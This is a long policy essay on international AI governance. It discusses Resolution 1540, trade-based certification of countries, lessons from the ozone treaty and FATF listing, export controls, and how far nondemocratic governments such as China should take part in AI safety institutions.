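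*United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540* (2004) orders all states to give no support to private groups or individuals seeking nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and to pass and enforce laws that prohibit anyone from making or acquiring them. States must also control related materials, which includes tracking and guarding them, policing borders and licensing exports. Each state had six months to send a first report to a committee of the Council. Chatham House's *Terrorism and Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004) noted that the resolution bound every UN member and was quicker than a treaty, but that its effect would depend largely on the committee and on help from other states.

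States without a vote still had some influence on the text. In *Security Council Resolution 1540*, Datan (2005) traced the drafts. From October 2003 until March 2004, they formally circulated among only the five permanent members, but other governments and campaigners also saw them. Some objected that the Council was acting as a legislature, or that the text would legitimize the weapons of states that already had them. The sponsors added a reference to disarmament after the draft went to a wider group, and another after an open debate on 22 April.

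These gains were modest. The disarmament references are in the preamble, and Datan suspected that Britain and the United States had expected the demand and held the wording back to use in bargaining. The drafters also dropped the word "interdict", which some governments feared would permit stopping ships. But China, a permanent member, refused to agree until they did, so the change is weak evidence of how much influence states outside the Council had.

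Nearly all states have reported on how they carry out Resolution 1540, but reporting is a weak measure of compliance. By November 2025, 185 states had reported and eight had not, according to the United Nations. States had sent 539 reports, an average of fewer than three each in two decades, according to a United Nations briefing. Only 48 had submitted plans for carrying out the resolution, and 24 had asked for help, according to the United Nations' *9973rd Meeting (AM)*. A ministry can write a report in a few weeks, but checking exports of laboratory equipment takes trained customs officers every day. The committee published its first technical guide to export controls only recently, according to *1540er* (2026), a newsletter from UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. States will review the resolution's progress in 2027, and the committee's mandate runs until November 2032, according to China's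 Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

Security Council Resolution 1540 may already cover a small part of AI safety. It defines a non-state actor as any person or entity not acting under a state's lawful authority, so an AI company can be one. It also requires states to control "related materials", which include technology on national control lists that could be used to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. A government that put a dangerous model's weights (its trained parameters) on such a list could argue that every state has to help control them. Other governments might well reject this reading, but the Council could confirm it in a short new resolution.

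A broader Security Council resolution on AI would probably have the same bias as Resolution 1540. China and the United States could each veto any limit on their own laboratories, so the Council would find it much easier to order all 193 UN member states to keep dangerous models away from terrorists. That would be useful, but much of the work would fall on countries that had done nothing to create the danger. Resolution 1540 only invites richer states to help with the cost, and an AI resolution ought to include a budget for this work.

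### Certifying countries

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose using trade instead. Two of the 12 authors worked for Microsoft. Their plan has five steps:

1. Some states agree on minimum safety standards and create an International AI Organization to maintain them.
2. Each member puts the standards into its own law. One possible version would require licenses for AI developers, for data centers with more than about 1,000 advanced chips, and for models trained with more than 10²⁴ calculations.
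3. The organization checks that a country has the right laws and can enforce them, and then certifies the country. It doesn't certify companies.
4. Members ban imports of products that contain AI from uncertified countries, and may also stop selling them chips and other inputs.
5. In a stronger version, a country has to put these trade bans into its own law before it can win certification.

Governments are often reluctant to punish a rule-breaker because each would prefer that another bear the burden. The fifth step addresses this by making punishment the default, so members would have to act together to avoid it. But if an important market left, others might follow, and Trager and colleagues acknowledge that the strong version could then become the weaker one. The plan covers only civilian AI, partly because arms control would take longer.

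Veria, a hypothetical middle-income country, was not invited to the founding talks. It has a data center with 1,500 H100 chips and a company that trains its own model to read medical scans. At ordinary efficiency, the data center could perform 10²⁴ calculations in under three weeks, so the company might well need a license under the new standards. The company sells $60 million of services a year, including $50 million to hospitals in member countries.

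Veria has broken no law and owes the members nothing, but its company loses five sixths of its sales when the bans take effect. The data center keeps running, though Veria can no longer replace its chips because every leading supplier is in a member country.

The company could avoid the import restriction by replacing its model with one rented from Google, because the proposal's list of national duties would let members import a product if the AI used to develop it was trained in a certified country. Veria would then depend more on foreign suppliers, and if the company's own model was harmless, the switch would make nobody safer. Elsewhere, the proposal says more strictly that a product's whole supply chain could involve only certified countries. Under that wording, renting a model would no longer help the company, and the restriction might also block exports from Verian firms that had never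 trained a model.

Veria's government would probably try to join. If a regulator with 30 specialists cost $4 million a year, that would be little compared with the $50 million of exports Veria would keep. Veria could also ask the new organization to monitor its companies and keep only the job of penalizing them. ICAO already gives similar practical help. After a 2016 audit found a serious safety problem in Kyrgyzstan's aviation system, experts from four countries went there to train officials, and Kyrgyzstan resolved the problem.

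Once certified, Veria would have to stop trading AI products with its uncertified neighbors under the strong version. It would then be applying a rule it had no part in writing to countries in the position it had just left.

The pressure would be uneven. The import ban would hardly affect a poor country that exports no AI, and the chip ban would affect it only when it tried to build a data center. A country that sold mainly to China could ignore the plan if China stayed out. The plan would work best on countries like Veria, which have a growing AI industry and customers in member states, and worst on any major power that chose not to join.

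The rules would also be hard to enforce at the border. A customs officer can find a shipment of chips but cannot tell who trained the software a factory used to design a brake. Trager and colleagues accept that software is harder to control than physical goods, so export controls would have to keep changing.

### Trade rules that worked for ozone

The 1987 Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, banned its parties from importing the controlled chemicals from non-parties starting in 1990 and from exporting them to non-parties starting in 1993. The parties also restricted imports of some products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators. They had to consider whether to ban products made with the chemicals but no longer containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with them, and decided in 1993 that this was not feasible. Many products made with AI similarly do not contain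 the AI used to make them.

The protocol treated non-parties more fairly than a simple trade ban would have, because they could keep trading if the parties found that they met the controls in full. An AI agreement could likewise judge a country by what it does, whether or not it has ratified the agreement.

Under the Montreal Protocol, developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the main ozone-depleting chemicals per person each year could delay their obligations by ten years. Rich countries stopped most use of CFCs, one group of these chemicals, by 1996, and developing countries did so by 2010. In 1990 the parties set up a fund that donors and recipients control jointly. China joined the protocol in 1991 and India in 1992, and eventually every UN member did.

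It is hard to say how much of this success came from the trade rules. China and India waited for the fund before joining, which suggests that money mattered more to them than the trade rules did. South Korea had more reason to fear a ban because it exported cars and electronics. Joining was also getting cheaper as substitutes for the chemicals became available. The trade threat and the money probably worked better together than either would have alone.

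A ten-year delay would be far too long for advanced AI. Two years would be more sensible for countries with no large data centers, since they have little dangerous development to control. A developing country that hosted a frontier laboratory should get money and expert help, but no delay.

### Blacklists without a treaty

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is closer to the certification plan because it puts countries on public lists and relies on banks to react. It has about 40 members but judges some 200 countries and territories by its anti-money-laundering standards, which are not a treaty. FATF's *grey list* (2026) names countries that have promised to fix serious weaknesses by agreed dates and are under closer monitoring. FATF's *High-Risk Jurisdictions subject to a Call for Action* asks all governments to require extra checks on transactions with countries on the black list and,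 in the worst cases, to apply counter-measures. The black list includes Iran, North Korea and Myanmar, according to AMLP Forum's *FATF maintains its call for action on Iran, North Korea and Myanmar*.

Even being on the milder grey list can be expensive. In a 2021 working paper for the International Monetary Fund, Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated that capital inflows fall by an average of 7.6 percent of gross domestic product when a country is grey-listed. For a $7 billion economy, roughly the size of Barbados's, that would be more than $500 million. The estimate is an average, and it is hard to separate the effect of the listing from that of the problems that led to it. Barbados, which was on the grey list from 2020 to 2024, is not a FATF member and takes part only through a Caribbean regional body.

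The lists do seem to change laws. Trager and colleagues report that 76 percent of countries complied with FATF's recommendations in 2022, up from 36 percent in 2012. They also warn that nobody can measure money laundering well enough to know whether there is less of it. Many countries could likewise pass the right AI laws while their regulators lack the staff to test a model. FATF now also checks whether a country's laws work in practice, and an AI organization should do this from the start.

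Listing works badly against a government that will accept isolation. FATF noted that Iran reported four times in 2024 and 2025 without any material change in the status of its action plan. North Korea has few foreign customers left to lose. In the Caribbean, foreign banks have sometimes dropped whole groups of customers, including honest businesses, because checking them cost more than the accounts were worth.

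### Market pressure in use now

The EU's AI Act already reaches companies in countries that had no vote on it. It applies to any provider that puts an AI system on the EU market, wherever it is based. It also applies to foreign companies if people in the EU use their system's output. A Kenyan firm that uses AI to screen job applicants for a German employer therefore has to comply, although the Act places no duty on Kenya's government.

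The EU AI Act can spread further in two ways. A developer may sell the same product everywhere to avoid making a special version for Europe, which gives Barbados some of the Act's protection without a law of its own. Governments may also copy the Act, which is riskier. Okolo and Raji cite critics who argue that European rules fit poorly with other countries' economies, social norms and capacity to enforce them. A small country might adopt a law of more than 100 articles but have only two people to apply it. The Act also exempts systems sold only for military, defense or national security purposes, and similar exemptions recur in the other jurisdictions covered by *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026).

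US export controls are blunter. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) traces them from October 2022, when Washington limited exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Washington later extended the limits to other places where it saw a risk of diversion. In January 2025 it published a framework that would also have controlled the weights of the most advanced closed models and capped chip sales to most countries. It withdrew the framework that May, before companies had to comply. Chip companies and some allied governments had objected, but a new administration had also taken office, so the objections may not have been decisive.

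The laws behind the framework remain, and in June 2026 the US government used export controls much more abruptly. In a letter to Anthropic, it required a license before any foreign person anywhere, including one working legally in the United States, could access the company's Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic could not sort users by nationality at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone. It also disputed that the security concern justified the order, according to KSAT's *French president urges US to share cutting-edge AI and democracies to cooperate* (2026).

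For a few weeks France was shut out just as Barbados was. Emmanuel Macron called the order "strictly nationalist" and pressed the United States to reopen access at that month's G7 summit. He argued that nobody would buy American AI if Washington could turn it off at any moment, according to Japan Today's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*. G7 leaders discussed a scheme for "trusted partners", and the models were available again by early July. France's complaint may or may not have helped, but France could raise it at the summit as a G7 member. Brazil, India, Kenya and South Korea attended part of the summit as guests, while most countries that had lost access did not take part.

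*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes turning chip controls into an international agreement. States that stayed out would lose access to the most advanced chips. The agreement would be easier to police than a ban on AI products, but it would need the cooperation of the main producers in the chip supply chain, such as Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan.

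At Bridgetown, Macron proposed making market access conditional on accepting the Paris Call's principles, which reverses the position he had been in that June. The call commits its supporters to improve independent assessment of the most advanced models, warn about serious incidents, hold developers accountable, and publish non-sensitive findings in a common format. Its first state signatories were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway, according to Al Bayan's *ماكرون يدفع نحو تشديد الرقابة على الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026).

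France could not easily carry out the threat alone, because the EU sets most of the rules for trade and for AI products in its market. Only three of those first signatories are EU members, and the participant list for the talks that produced the call included no official EU representative. The principles would also have to become tests that a company can pass or fail. The idea is promising if Macron means that companies must accept the principles, since that puts the burden on the few developers who can cause the most harm. But if he means that governments must accept them, a harmless company like Veria's could be shut out because its government had not signed a declaration.

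### What say outsiders could have

In Bridgetown, Mia Mottley said small states often get no chance to comment on rules that apply to them, allAfrica reported. An older dispute over shrimp shows how procedure can help. In 1996 the United States banned shrimp imports from countries it had not certified as protecting sea turtles from fishing nets. India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO).

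In 1998 the WTO's appeal judges accepted the aim of the ban but found that the United States had applied it unfairly. Countries seeking certification had no formal hearing, received no written reasons and could not appeal. The United States had given Caribbean and western Atlantic countries three years to adapt, but the four complainants only about four months. It then improved its procedures and began to accept other methods that protected turtles equally well. Malaysia complained again, but the judges upheld the revised scheme in 2001.

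Trager and colleagues argue that trade law would allow their AI-related import bans on grounds such as safety and national security. Trade law probably does accept those grounds, but the shrimp case suggests that a ban also needs fair procedures to survive a challenge. A challenge would be weaker today because the WTO's appeal body stopped working in December 2019, after the United States blocked the appointment of new judges. A government that loses a case can now leave it unresolved by appealing.

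Most of the rights that an AI scheme might give outsiders already exist somewhere:

| Right | Where it exists | What it changed |
|---|---|---|
| Observer seat | Meetings of the Montreal Protocol | China and India attended before joining, and helped to win the fund |
| Notice and comment | WTO rules on product regulations | The EU delayed its deforestation rules by a year in 2024 after Brazil and others complained, though European firms had complained too |
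| Written reasons | US shrimp certification since 1999 | Countries can see what they need to fix |
| Appeal | An independent UN reviewer for people on the Al-Qaida sanctions list | Dozens of names came off the list |
| Transition period | Montreal Protocol | Developing countries had ten more years to comply |
| Open right to join | Montreal Protocol | Every UN member joined |

The first two rights work best for countries that are already strong. China and India got a hearing on ozone because their future factories could have undone everyone else's work, and Brazil has leverage because it sells Europe a great deal of beef and soy. Barbados could make an equally good argument and change nothing. Written reasons and an independent appeal are worth more to a small state because they depend less on what it can threaten. The UN's sanctions reviewer is a good model. If the reviewer recommends removing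 a name from the sanctions list, it comes off unless all 15 members of the committee disagree or one of them takes the case to the Security Council. States have no comparable appeal against being put on FATF's lists.

Countries can join the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) only by invitation, so meeting its standards doesn't earn them a seat. To give countries an open right to join, an AI organization's rules should require it to certify any country that passes its tests, without a vote that would let a rival block certification. Certified countries should also have a say over later changes to the standards.

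Giving affected countries 60 days to comment and a written answer within three months would add little delay to an ordinary standard, which usually takes years. In an emergency, such as the theft of a model that could help someone make a pathogen, members should cut off access at once and hear the affected country afterwards. The measure could expire after six months unless members renewed it and gave their reasons.

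In *International governance of civilian AI via jurisdictional certification*, Harack (2024) considers it an advantage that the certification plan needs no treaty. Without one, governments could start sooner, each by changing its own trade law. But Veria would then be heard only to the extent that each country's law allowed, whereas a treaty could give it the same rights against all members even before it joined.

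## Whether and how nondemocratic governments should take part

The right to comment on a safety rule or appeal against it belongs to governments, and in many countries the people did not choose their government. V-Dem, a research institute in Sweden that rates political systems, counted 91 autocracies and 88 democracies at the end of 2024, with about 72 percent of the world's people living in the autocracies. It classes China, Russia, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, India and Singapore as autocracies, though the Economist Intelligence Unit calls India and Singapore flawed democracies.

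China's government has to help set limits on the most dangerous AI because nobody else can make Chinese laboratories obey them. But being able to enforce those limits does not give it a good claim to speak for 1.4 billion people about surveillance or free speech. Most of the disagreement over nondemocratic governments comes from treating enforcing limits and representing citizens as the same role.

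### Democracies first

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made the best-known case for starting with democracies in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He proposed that a coalition of democracies secure its own chip supply, develop AI quickly, and keep chips and chipmaking machines from its adversaries. The coalition would use its lead to gain military superiority and share AI's benefits with countries that supported its strategy of promoting democracy. As more countries joined, even its worst adversaries would eventually be better off if they stopped competing with it.

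Amodei has a strong reason for worrying about autocracies in particular. Dictators need soldiers, police and censors to carry out their orders, and these people sometimes refuse. *The Adolescence of Technology*, his January 2026 essay, argues that drones and surveillance systems run by AI would remove this limit. He puts the Chinese Communist Party first on his list of dangers because it combines strong AI, autocratic rule and an existing surveillance state. Democracies with advanced AI come second, and AI companies, including his own, come fourth. He also describes himself as skeptical of most international cooperation on AI, with biological weapons as a possible exception.

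By June, Amodei had made the coalition easier to join. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* would let members keep full authority over their own affairs and would admit "less naturally aligned" countries that met the coalition's standards. These countries would have to reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards on matters such as mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Singapore could probably meet those terms, but China's government would have to dismantle much of the system it uses to stay in power.

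In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) went further. The last step of its plan is for democratic governments to try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance, and he writes that the steps need not happen strictly in order. *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, an opinion article in The New Indian Express, lists four levels of coordination with China in the plan, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause. Amodei therefore no longer expects autocracies to change before anyone negotiates with them, although he still wants to deny them chips. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and would gain from chip controls, which is a reason to examine the argument carefully but doesn't refute it.

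The main weakness of a democracies-only institution is that it would leave out much of advanced AI development. A coalition without China could not inspect the Chinese laboratories, which built about a third of the notable models of 2025. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the Chinese model Kimi K3 ranked in the top three on one performance index, and Alibaba's Qwen models had nearly a billion downloads. Veronika Blablová's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (CEIAS, 2026) cites studies that found some leading Chinese models easier to jailbreak than comparable Western ones. Many developing countries are adopting these models because they are cheap, so the countries with the weakest defenses would benefit least from the coalition's rules.

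The coalition might also make China less willing to slow down. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* objects that Amodei ignores the security dilemma, in which one country's defensive steps look like aggression to another and lead to an arms race. The New Indian Express article makes a similar point using a two-player race model from researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. In one outcome, the leader pauses and the laggard races to catch up. In the model, the laggard stops doing this if it fears catastrophe more, but not if its chip supply is cut. The result is suggestive, but a real laggard without chips may not be able to make much progress.

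Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, expects China to reject any deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and wants the United States to threaten trade restrictions to get a mutual deal. That would be a better use of chip controls, since China would have something to gain by agreeing.

Many democracies may not want to join such a coalition. In *How To Manage Tech Competition with China*, McFaul favors limiting China's access to sensitive technology but expects developing countries that depend on Chinese goods and investment to refuse a division into two blocs. Brazil and South Africa, both democracies, are founding members of WAICO.

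### Every state that can build dangerous systems

In *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, a direct reply to Amodei, Jordan Ryan (2026) points out that a pathogen designed with AI would infect people whether or not their government belonged to a coalition. He argues that inspectors need to see the places where the danger is, which may not be the places they trust, and that governments are more likely to obey rules they helped to write. In the nuclear age, governments formed alliances, but they also created the IAEA and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which they designed for rivals as well as friends.

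Ryan wants the General Assembly to start a process on verifying frontier AI, with a central role for the states most exposed to biological and cyber attacks. A body with wider legitimacy than any one coalition would then have the power to certify the most dangerous systems and, if necessary, restrict them. Granting that power is by far the hardest step, because neither the United States nor China would have to accept it.

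*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the scale of AI training and ban some dangerous research, while people kept access to existing AI applications. Because the members would not trust each other, inspectors would track AI chips to check that nobody exceeded the training limits. Under this plan, how a government came to power matters little compared with whether it has AI chips and will let inspectors count them.

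NIPP (2026), an American defense policy institute, considers it a category mistake to apply arms control to AI, because arms control works by counting weapons and capping their number. AI is a general-purpose technology, and countries compete over the chips, factories, talent and energy behind it. The New Indian Express article adds that a data center training its own successor looks the same from outside as one answering questions about recipes. Similarly, the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty left out underground nuclear tests because other countries could not reliably detect them from a distance.

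These objections are much stronger against some limits than others. A limit on how fast AI improves itself would need a way to measure that speed, which nobody has. Chips are physical objects made in a few factories, so inspectors could count most of them, though some would be smuggled. Including China from the start makes sense for rules that can be verified. Without verification, a promise from any government, elected or not, would be worth little.

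### Every state, as of right

Article 2 of the UN Charter bases the organization on the sovereign equality of its members. China applies that principle to AI in its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, where it argues that all countries have equal rights to develop and use AI, whatever their size, strength or social system, and opposes exclusive groups based on ideology. More than 140 states co-sponsored China's 2024 resolution on building AI capacity, so this position appeals to many states besides autocracies.

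There is a good practical case for including nondemocratic governments. If membership depended on democracy, someone would have to grade the candidates, and this would quickly become contentious, since two indexes already disagree about whether India is a democracy. Rich countries would probably do the grading, and some of them once ruled the countries they would be grading. Exclusion would also penalize people for how they are governed. If the countries V-Dem classifies as autocracies had no seats, nearly three quarters of humanity would have no government taking part, and more than half would have none even if India counted as a democracy.

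But sovereign equality is a rule about states, and it can protect a government from its own citizens. Michael Caster of the human rights group ARTICLE 19 argues, also in CEIAS, that China's multilateralism rests on "cyber sovereignty", under which each state controls its own networks and information with little regard for human rights law. He adds that China prefers forums where only governments negotiate over those that include companies and civil society. According to Chatham House, when Chinese leaders call for AI to stay under human control, they effectively mean control by Communist Party bodies such as the Cyberspace Administration.

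A right to membership also need not mean an equal say in everything. Universal membership is a sensible rule for who may attend, but it leaves open which matters members may decide.

### How nondemocratic governments use standards and treaties

The clearest warning comes from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), where Chinese companies including ZTE, Dahua and China Telecom proposed standards for facial recognition and video monitoring, according to drafts the Financial Times obtained in 2019. The newspaper reported that governments in Africa, the Middle East and Asia often adopt ITU standards as policy, so a company that writes one can gain both customers and influence over how a city watches its residents. Human rights groups rarely take part, because the ITU's members are governments and organizations that pay to join.

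The same year, Huawei and Chinese state bodies proposed that the ITU develop "New IP", a replacement for some of the internet's basic protocols. Carolina Caeiro, Kate Jones and Emily Taylor warned in *Technical Standards and Human Rights: The Case of New IP* (2021) that New IP could give network operators, and the governments behind them, much more control over what users do. European governments and internet engineers objected, and the ITU did not adopt the plan, though parts of it later reappeared under other names.

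This evidence is stronger on what companies and governments tried to do than on what they achieved. Police can misuse a camera that meets no international standard, and nobody has shown that an ITU text caused a particular abuse. The companies also had an ordinary commercial reason to propose standards that suited their products. Still, a small committee with no critics present is clearly a bad place to set surveillance standards.

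Larger negotiations have gone better. Russia led the campaign for a UN treaty on cybercrime, and in December 2019 the General Assembly voted 79 to 60, with 33 abstentions, to draft one. Near the end of the talks, in August 2024, Iran asked to remove a clause against using the treaty to suppress human rights. The request failed by 102 votes to 23, with 26 abstentions. Human rights groups still consider the treaty dangerous because it lets governments collect and share electronic evidence about a wide range of offenses. It would probably have been worse if the democracies that initially opposed drafting it had stayed away.

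Votes do not always divide by type of government. In October 2022, the UN Human Rights Council voted 19 to 17 against debating a UN report on abuses in China's Xinjiang region. Senegal and Indonesia, which both held competitive elections, voted with China, and Brazil, India and Mexico abstained. An institution that excluded autocracies could still have a majority that preferred not to offend China.

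### Weapons and disease

Two arms agreements that the Soviet Union joined had very different results. It ratified the Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975 without inspections, and then secretly ran a weapons program with tens of thousands of staff. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles let the Soviet Union and the United States inspect each other's sites, and by 1991 they had destroyed 2,692 missiles, more than two thirds of them Soviet. According to the United States, which withdrew in 2019, Russia broke that treaty many years later, after the inspections had ended.

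The Soviet Union was a one-party state when it signed both agreements, so its form of government cannot explain the difference. Inspection probably explains much of it, although missiles are also easier to count than laboratory flasks. This is only partly encouraging for AI, because a large data center is hard to hide, like a missile base, but the work done inside it is hard to check, like the work in a biology laboratory.

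Democracies have also obstructed inspection. The United States rejected a draft system for verifying compliance with the biological weapons ban in 2001, after years of negotiation. Ryan cites this as a reason to start designing verification for AI early.

China has a limited record in arms control. The Quincy Institute, which favors a restrained US foreign policy, notes that the main agreements limiting nuclear arsenals were between Washington and Moscow, and that China, which had a smaller force, usually stayed out. The two superpowers could leave China out then, but an AI agreement would have to include it.

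Public health offers the most encouraging example of cooperation with nondemocratic governments. In 1958 a Soviet deputy health minister, Viktor Zhdanov, proposed that the World Health Organization eradicate smallpox, and the Soviet Union later donated more than a billion doses of vaccine. American and Soviet experts worked together through some of the worst years of the Cold War. The last natural case occurred in 1977 in Somalia, which was then ruled by a military dictator. All governments had an interest in ending smallpox, and each could see whether the campaign was working.

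Reporting outbreaks has gone less well. China concealed the scale of SARS in early 2003, and governments then agreed on stricter rules that require a state to notify the World Health Organization within 24 hours of assessing a possible international emergency. In January 2020 Chinese laboratories had the genetic sequence of the new coronavirus for more than a week before the authorities shared it. Officials in an autocracy often fear their superiors more than an international organization, and an AI laboratory in Shenzhen might hide an accident for the same reason. Companies in democracies hide accidents too, but journalists and courts there are more likely to find out. An incident-reporting system therefore needs a second source of information, such as monitoring by other countries or direct reports from employees who are protected from retaliation.

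### Setting limits and speaking for a people

A government that does not represent its people can still be a necessary partner. Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane's "The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions" (2006) helps explain how an institution that includes such governments could still deserve support. Buchanan and Keohane consider an institution legitimate if it has the right to rule, which is a lower standard than being just. People still need institutions while they disagree about justice, so they need a way to decide which ones to support.

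Buchanan and Keohane argue that the consent of states is not enough to make global institutions legitimate. Some governments violate their own people's rights and cannot confer legitimacy, and weak states often agree because they have no real choice. The consent of democratic states isn't enough either, because global rules also affect people who live under other governments. Worldwide democracy would be a better source of authority, but it does not exist and nobody knows how to build it soon.

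They propose judging an institution mostly by its conduct. It must not persistently violate basic human rights, it must provide benefits that people could not get from a feasible alternative, and it must broadly follow its own procedures and goals. Democratic states should normally continue to consent to it. It should also give outsiders, such as journalists and independent experts, enough information to challenge its actions and the standards it uses to judge itself.

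By this test, an institution that included China and inspected laboratories for pathogen risks could be legitimate. Its benefit would be large, because a coalition without China could not provide the same protection. It would lose its legitimacy if it helped governments track dissidents or excused its most powerful members from inspection. China's signature would count as a promise to control Chinese laboratories, but it would be very weak evidence of what Chinese citizens think.

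Buchanan and Keohane's argument is weakest where it gives democratic states a special place. Vietnam's government could fairly ask why American consent matters more than its own, especially when American companies create much of the danger from advanced AI. Buchanan and Keohane could reply that Americans can vote their government out, but American voters have no particular reason to protect people in Vietnam.

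In "Artificial Intelligence and the Political Legitimacy of Global Governance" (2022), Eva Erman and Markus Furendal argue that legitimacy requires at least a democratic minimum, with some opportunity for people to shape the rules they live under as equals. They object that most writers on AI governance consider only whether it will produce good results. A wise and kind dictator might produce those too, but people would still have no part in deciding the rules. Erman and Furendal distinguish the authority to make basic political decisions from the authority to carry out tasks that a democratic body has delegated. They conclude that much of today's global AI governance does not meet the democratic minimum.

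Their argument counts against the coalition of democracies as well as against China. A coalition that used trade bans to impose its rules on Laos would govern people who had not voted for any of its members. But if meeting the democratic minimum were a condition for starting, countries could not agree on a limit for pathogen design until several large ones became democracies. The minimum is more useful as a guide to which powers an institution should have. Deciding whether a model gives dangerous help with a virus is a fairly technical task, but deciding how much surveillance people should accept is a basic political choice, and an unelected government has a weak claim to make it for anyone.

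### Designs between exclusion and full membership

The simplest intermediate design is an institution that admits every state with advanced AI but deals only with the use of AI to make biological weapons, loss of control over AI, attacks on critical systems and the reporting of serious accidents. Speech, policing and elections would stay outside its mandate.

The wording would need care because governments use "safety" to mean very different things. A 2024 Chinese technical document on generative AI services lists 31 safety risks, and the first group covers violations of "core socialist values", such as inciting people to overthrow the state. Developers must test their models against a bank of questions covering these risks. A foreign regulator that recognized a Chinese safety certificate as a whole might approve political censorship along with tests for real dangers. Recognizing test results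 separately for each hazard would avoid this.

Some bodies seat experts as individuals, as the UN's Scientific Panel does. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a private series of meetings, have gone further on substance. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists agreed on "red lines" that included AI copying itself without human approval and helping to make weapons of mass destruction. Such experts can say things that diplomats can't, but their individual status gives them only limited protection. The Soviet physicist Andrei Sakharov, who had urged his government to accept a nuclear test ban, spent almost seven years in internal exile for criticizing the government. An AI institution could let experts submit dissenting views anonymously, and it shouldn't treat a unanimous text as strong evidence that every expert agrees.

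Seats for civil society would add independent representatives only if governments could not choose who fills them. The International Labour Organization gives each country two votes for its government, one for its employers and one for its workers. When the Soviet Union rejoined in 1954, Western employers protested that a Soviet factory manager was just another government delegate. Governments can also keep critics out. China blocked the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, from becoming an observer at the UN's intellectual property agency in 2020 and 2021 because of a dispute connected with Taiwan. An AI institution should let an independent committee admit observers, and no single state should have a veto.

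Exiled representatives are harder to include. After Myanmar's army seized power in 2021, the General Assembly put off deciding who represented the country, which left the ousted government's ambassador in the seat. He may well speak for more of Myanmar's people than the generals do, but he cannot give inspectors access to sites there. Exiles should have a right to give evidence, since they could be valuable witnesses on surveillance, but the seat on a safety committee should go to whoever controls the laboratories.

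Amodei's coalition would attach human rights conditions to the benefits of membership. The European Union has attached similar conditions to trade. In August 2020 it withdrew part of Cambodia's duty-free access, affecting about a fifth of the country's exports to Europe, after the government banned the main opposition party. The party remained banned. Such conditions probably work better when they apply to particular uses of AI than when they apply to whole countries. A supplier can refuse to provide police with face-tracking software and still sell a hospital a model for reading X-rays, so that patients don't lose a useful tool because of a government they didn't choose.

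### China, from Bletchley to Shenzhen

The British government invited China to the 2023 Bletchley summit despite objections from some of its own politicians. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, argued that a serious AI strategy had to try to engage all the leading AI powers. China sent a vice minister and, like Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, supported the summit's declaration. The text, as reproduced by Digital Watch, recognizes the need to protect human rights but accepts that approaches may differ with national circumstances and laws. This flexibility made it easier for very different governments to agree.

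China had no part in the practical work that followed. On the summit's second day, a smaller group of governments agreed with leading companies on testing models before release. China has also never belonged to the network of AI safety institutes, although Chinese institutions formed a counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, in early 2025. The network could invite Chinese experts to one joint test of an open-weight model such as Qwen, which would expose no American secrets.

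China's state press has effectively criticized a plan to slow AI for leaving China out. When Amodei proposed the slowdown in September 2026 and other American company heads backed him, China Daily compared the plan to a club that writes its rules before announcing the guest list. It wrote that a safety framework without China "is not quite global", as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*. The newspaper also accused the companies of trying to hold China back, but it supported talks on risks that neither China nor the United States can manage alone.

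Those talks have progressed slowly. In 2024 Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed that humans must keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Little followed until May 2026, when Xi and Donald Trump agreed in Beijing to start a government dialogue on AI. TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* reports that Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, spoke of a protocol to keep powerful models away from non-state actors.

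In September, at a summit in Washington, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel to communicate about AI incidents. The White House said the dialogue would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Trump also told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that he did not want to open U.S. technology to China (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*).

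Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to stay under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that both leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military operations (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). If both governments mean it, this goes well beyond the 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons. The Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) was vaguer and mentioned only cooperation on safety risks and human control.

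The meeting produced no major breakthrough, and the two countries' trade truce expires in January, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Three days before the presidents met, Washington restricted remote access to some advanced chips and servers, and Beijing objected. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks an AI arms control treaty is very unlikely for the foreseeable future, but that Trump's confidence in the American lead makes him more willing to talk, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

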